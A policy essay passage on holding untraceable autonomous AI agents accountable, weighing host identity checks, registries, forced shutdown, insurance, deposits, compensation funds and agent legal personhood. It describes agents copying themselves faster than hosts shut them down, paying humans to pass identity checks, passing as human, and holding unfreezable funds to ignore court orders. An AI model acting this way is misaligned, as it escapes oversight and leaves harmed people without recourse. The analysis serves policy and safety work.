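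In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, listed the proposal as not enacted. The department does not appear to have finalised it since. Trump revoked Biden's order but had signed the 2021 order himself, so the department could probably still revive the identity checks.

Newer measures instead target foreign use of data centres. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2026 would have cloud companies check whether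 certain foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI. Neither would reveal who rents a $20 server for an agent.

Even the 2024 proposal would have missed many operators, because it did not require hosts to verify Americans in the same way. A foreign operator could pose as an American, use a stolen identity or have someone else rent the machine. Identity checks may be a bigger obstacle for an agent that has copied itself, since it has no identity documents and the models AISI tested in 2025 did badly at passing such checks. But an agent with money could perhaps pay a person to sign up. Qu and colleagues note that a website already lets agents hire people for errands.

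Comments from two groups illustrate the opposition to the 2024 proposal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence about the threat or about how the checks would reduce it, and warned that foreign customers might suspect American interference. i2Coalition, which submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), is a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer staff to run such a programme.

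The cost of a check matters less the longer a customer stays. If a check costs $2 and the host makes $5 a month from the server, the check takes 40% of the first month's profit but only about 3% of the first year's. Hosts that rent machines by the hour would be affected most. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons to rent servers without giving a name, and a host that stores passports creates a new risk of theft.

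Since 2022, India has required hosts, and VPN services that hide their users' internet addresses, to keep verified customer names for five years. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India while continuing to serve customers there from abroad.

### Payment accounts, names and registries

A payment company can vouch for a customer, as Stripe does for agents that buy from Cloudflare, so the host does not have to run its own check. The payment company verifies that someone has an account and a means of payment, but that person may not be the one who instructs the agent, and may be a victim of card theft. This arrangement also gives one company a list of everything the agent buys.

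Some people give an agent their bank password. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Meta's agent Muse from moving money this way. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the firm nor the client could control the agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. An investigator can trace a shared password to a real person but can't tell from it whether that person or the agent made the payment.

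The customer-identification rules for financial institutions only partly cover cryptocurrency. The GENIUS Act extends them to stablecoin issuers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains, but an agent paid from another wallet may avoid these checks too.

Agents could instead carry their own identifiers. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that each agent issue itself a cryptographic identity and build a public record of completed work, to which others could add permanent reports of misconduct. The cryptography proves that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which person is responsible for the agent. An agent with a bad record can also discard its identity and easily create another. Because the record is permanent, a false report from a competitor could do lasting harm.

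The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026, is meant to do for agents what the domain name system does for websites. Lopez describes the hope that, with security certificates, it will let people trace a misbehaving agent to the human who launched it. But an ordinary website certificate proves only that someone controls a domain name, and registrars now hide most owners' details from the public for privacy reasons. If agent names work the same way, a victim would need the registrar's cooperation or a court order to learn the owner's registered name, which might be false. A domain costs little more than $10 a year, so the price would deter few operators. GoDaddy, which has promoted the service, sells domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one.

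Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* would add a Federal Trade Commission registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", according to his office's summary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as having companies that provide agents to consumers register, certify that they meet privacy and security duties, and lose their registration if they break the rules. Outside bodies could certify them, and the standards agency NIST would choose or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration status. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

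The registry is part of a plan to open large online platforms to consumers' shopping agents, so it would cover only agents whose providers want that access. An operator who builds an agent from open-source software and uses it to send email has no reason to register. The bill also requires auditable records of what agents do, which would help investigators but would also document the user's online life in detail. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't address who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

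Honest operators, who are already the easiest to find, will adopt all these identifiers first. Registration would put pressure on other operators only if email companies, hosts and shops refused unregistered agents. This might work for agents that disclose what they are, but it would also give operators a reason to make their agents pass as human.

### Stopping the agent after a complaint

When the operator can't be traced, the host is usually the only party left that can act. A law could require the host to disconnect an agent within a fixed time after receiving credible evidence of harm, whether or not it knows the customer's name. This would also work against a sealed agent, because protected hardware keeps the host from reading the agent's memory but not from cutting the power.

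Fast shutdown matters most if agents can copy themselves. In Qu and colleagues' analysis, a family of copies survives if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. The family dies out if hosts remove each copy after an average of one week, but doubles about every 24 days if they take two weeks. The calculation assumes that every host responds, and a few that ignore complaints could allow the family to survive.

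The best objection to requiring hosts to suspend agents whose operators don't reply is that silence is poor evidence of abandonment. An operator may be in hospital while their agent answers customers' questions well. The host's duty to suspend an agent should therefore depend on evidence of harm, and the operator's failure to reply should affect only how long the suspension lasts. Suspension also doesn't compensate the victim, however quickly the host acts.

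### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require operators to carry insurance, as drivers must. A host would then ask for proof of insurance before renting out a machine for an agent. If the chance of a $20,000 claim is one in 4,000 each month, as assumed earlier, cover would cost $5 a month before the insurer's own expenses, or a quarter of the rent on a $20 server.

It is hard to say who is insured. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks lies in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Anat Lior, who advises an insurance company, told Douglas that existing policies already cover much of this risk, as when malpractice insurance covers a doctor's use of AI. Lior did not expect AI exclusions to spread as exclusions for cyberattacks once did.

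Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and defamation, so a business with that clause in its policy would not be insured under it for an accusation its agent wrote. Home insurance is unlikely to help a hobbyist who charges fees, because it commonly excludes business activities.

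Compulsory insurance is particularly weak when the operator can't be found. A person who hides their name won't apply for a policy, and an operator who loses interest will stop paying the premium, so the cover lapses just as the agent becomes unsupervised. Requiring the host to suspend the agent when its insurance lapses would solve the second problem, but the rule would be hard to enforce if the operator told the host that the machine runs a website.

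Lior favours strict liability, at least until the technology is safer, and compares an agent to a tiger whose owner must pay if it escapes, however good the cage. Insurance would help victims collect compensation under such a rule, but both the rule and the insurance still require someone to identify the agent's owner.

### Money staked in advance

An operator could instead deposit money before launching the agent, and a victim could claim against it. Unlike insurance, a deposit doesn't require the operator to be identified, and it stays in place if the operator dies, hides or throws away the keys. A host could require a deposit before accepting any agent, even one that had copied itself.

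The right size for a deposit is hard to set. A $500 deposit equals 25 months' rent on a server that costs $20 a month, which is enough to drive away many hobbyists, yet it covers only 2.5% of a $20,000 loss. Someone also has to decide the claims. Xu suggests replacing the court with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them when certain conditions are met. This can work when the question is whether an agent completed a computation. But no program can reliably decide whether a freelancer steals from customers, so a defamation claim over that accusation would need a human arbitrator, whose fee might exceed the deposit. Xu would also let agents stake their reputation as collateral, but losing it would not compensate the victim.

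### A compensation fund

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, using a levy on insurers that ultimately comes from everyone's premiums. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by agents whose operators can't be found, using a levy on hosts or model providers. A levy of about 42 cents per machine per month would cover the losses assumed earlier for a million machines. If an operator were found later, the fund could sue to recover its money.

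The fund is the option most likely to pay the competitor. But it makes careful operators pay for careless ones, and it invites fraud, since two friends could stage an attack by an "unknown" agent and share the money. The British scheme restricts claims for property damage by untraced drivers partly for this reason. Fraud would be a bigger problem with agents because most of the harm they do is financial, and financial losses are easier to fake than injuries. The fund could require claimants to report the agent to its host promptly and hand over the original messages.

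### Making the agent a legal person

If no responsible human can be found, a legislature could make the agent itself legally liable. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality, modelled on that of companies, under which a victim could sue an agent and a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. Their reasons are practical and don't depend on whether an agent has feelings.

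In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

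Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the main danger is people using the agent as a shield. An operator could put $50 in an agent's wallet, let it take the risks and tell victims to sue the agent. To prevent this, they would attach the agent's duties to its assets, for instance by letting courts seize its funds, and also keep the people who enabled or profited from the launch liable. With those safeguards, however, legal personality adds little, because victims who can sue those people and recover money from the agent's funds hardly need the agent as a defendant. Personality would add something only for a true Lucy, with its own money and no human left to sue. But an agent like that could hold its money in bitcoin, which nobody can freeze, and a court couldn't count on it to obey an order.

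### The abandoned freelance agent

The freelance agent is almost certainly not like Lucy, because a person rented its server and wrote its instructions. The competitor can complain to the host without knowing why that person has stopped responding.

The host took its rent from the wallet and may have no name on file, but it can still disconnect the machine and copy the disk. The disk holds the API key that the operator supplied for a commercial model. The key is a better clue than the host's own records, because the model provider has probably been charging somebody's card for its use. With a court order, the competitor could learn whose card it is. If the operator paid for the model in cryptocurrency too, the competitor may be unable to trace them any further.

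Suppose the host acts 90 days after the operator fell silent. Rent has taken $60 from the wallet, leaving $440 towards the competitor's $10,000 loss. The competitor would need a judgment and access to the private key to collect that $440. The operator had no general legal duty to buy insurance or leave a deposit, and no fund covers the rest of the loss.

If the operator has died, the competitor can claim against the estate, though the deadline for such claims is often short. The position of a client who hired the agent after the death is less clear, because a dead person can't make a contract and the executor may never have heard of the agent.

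If nobody complains, the agent will probably stop working when the operator's card expires and the model provider stops accepting its API calls, before the money for server rent runs out.
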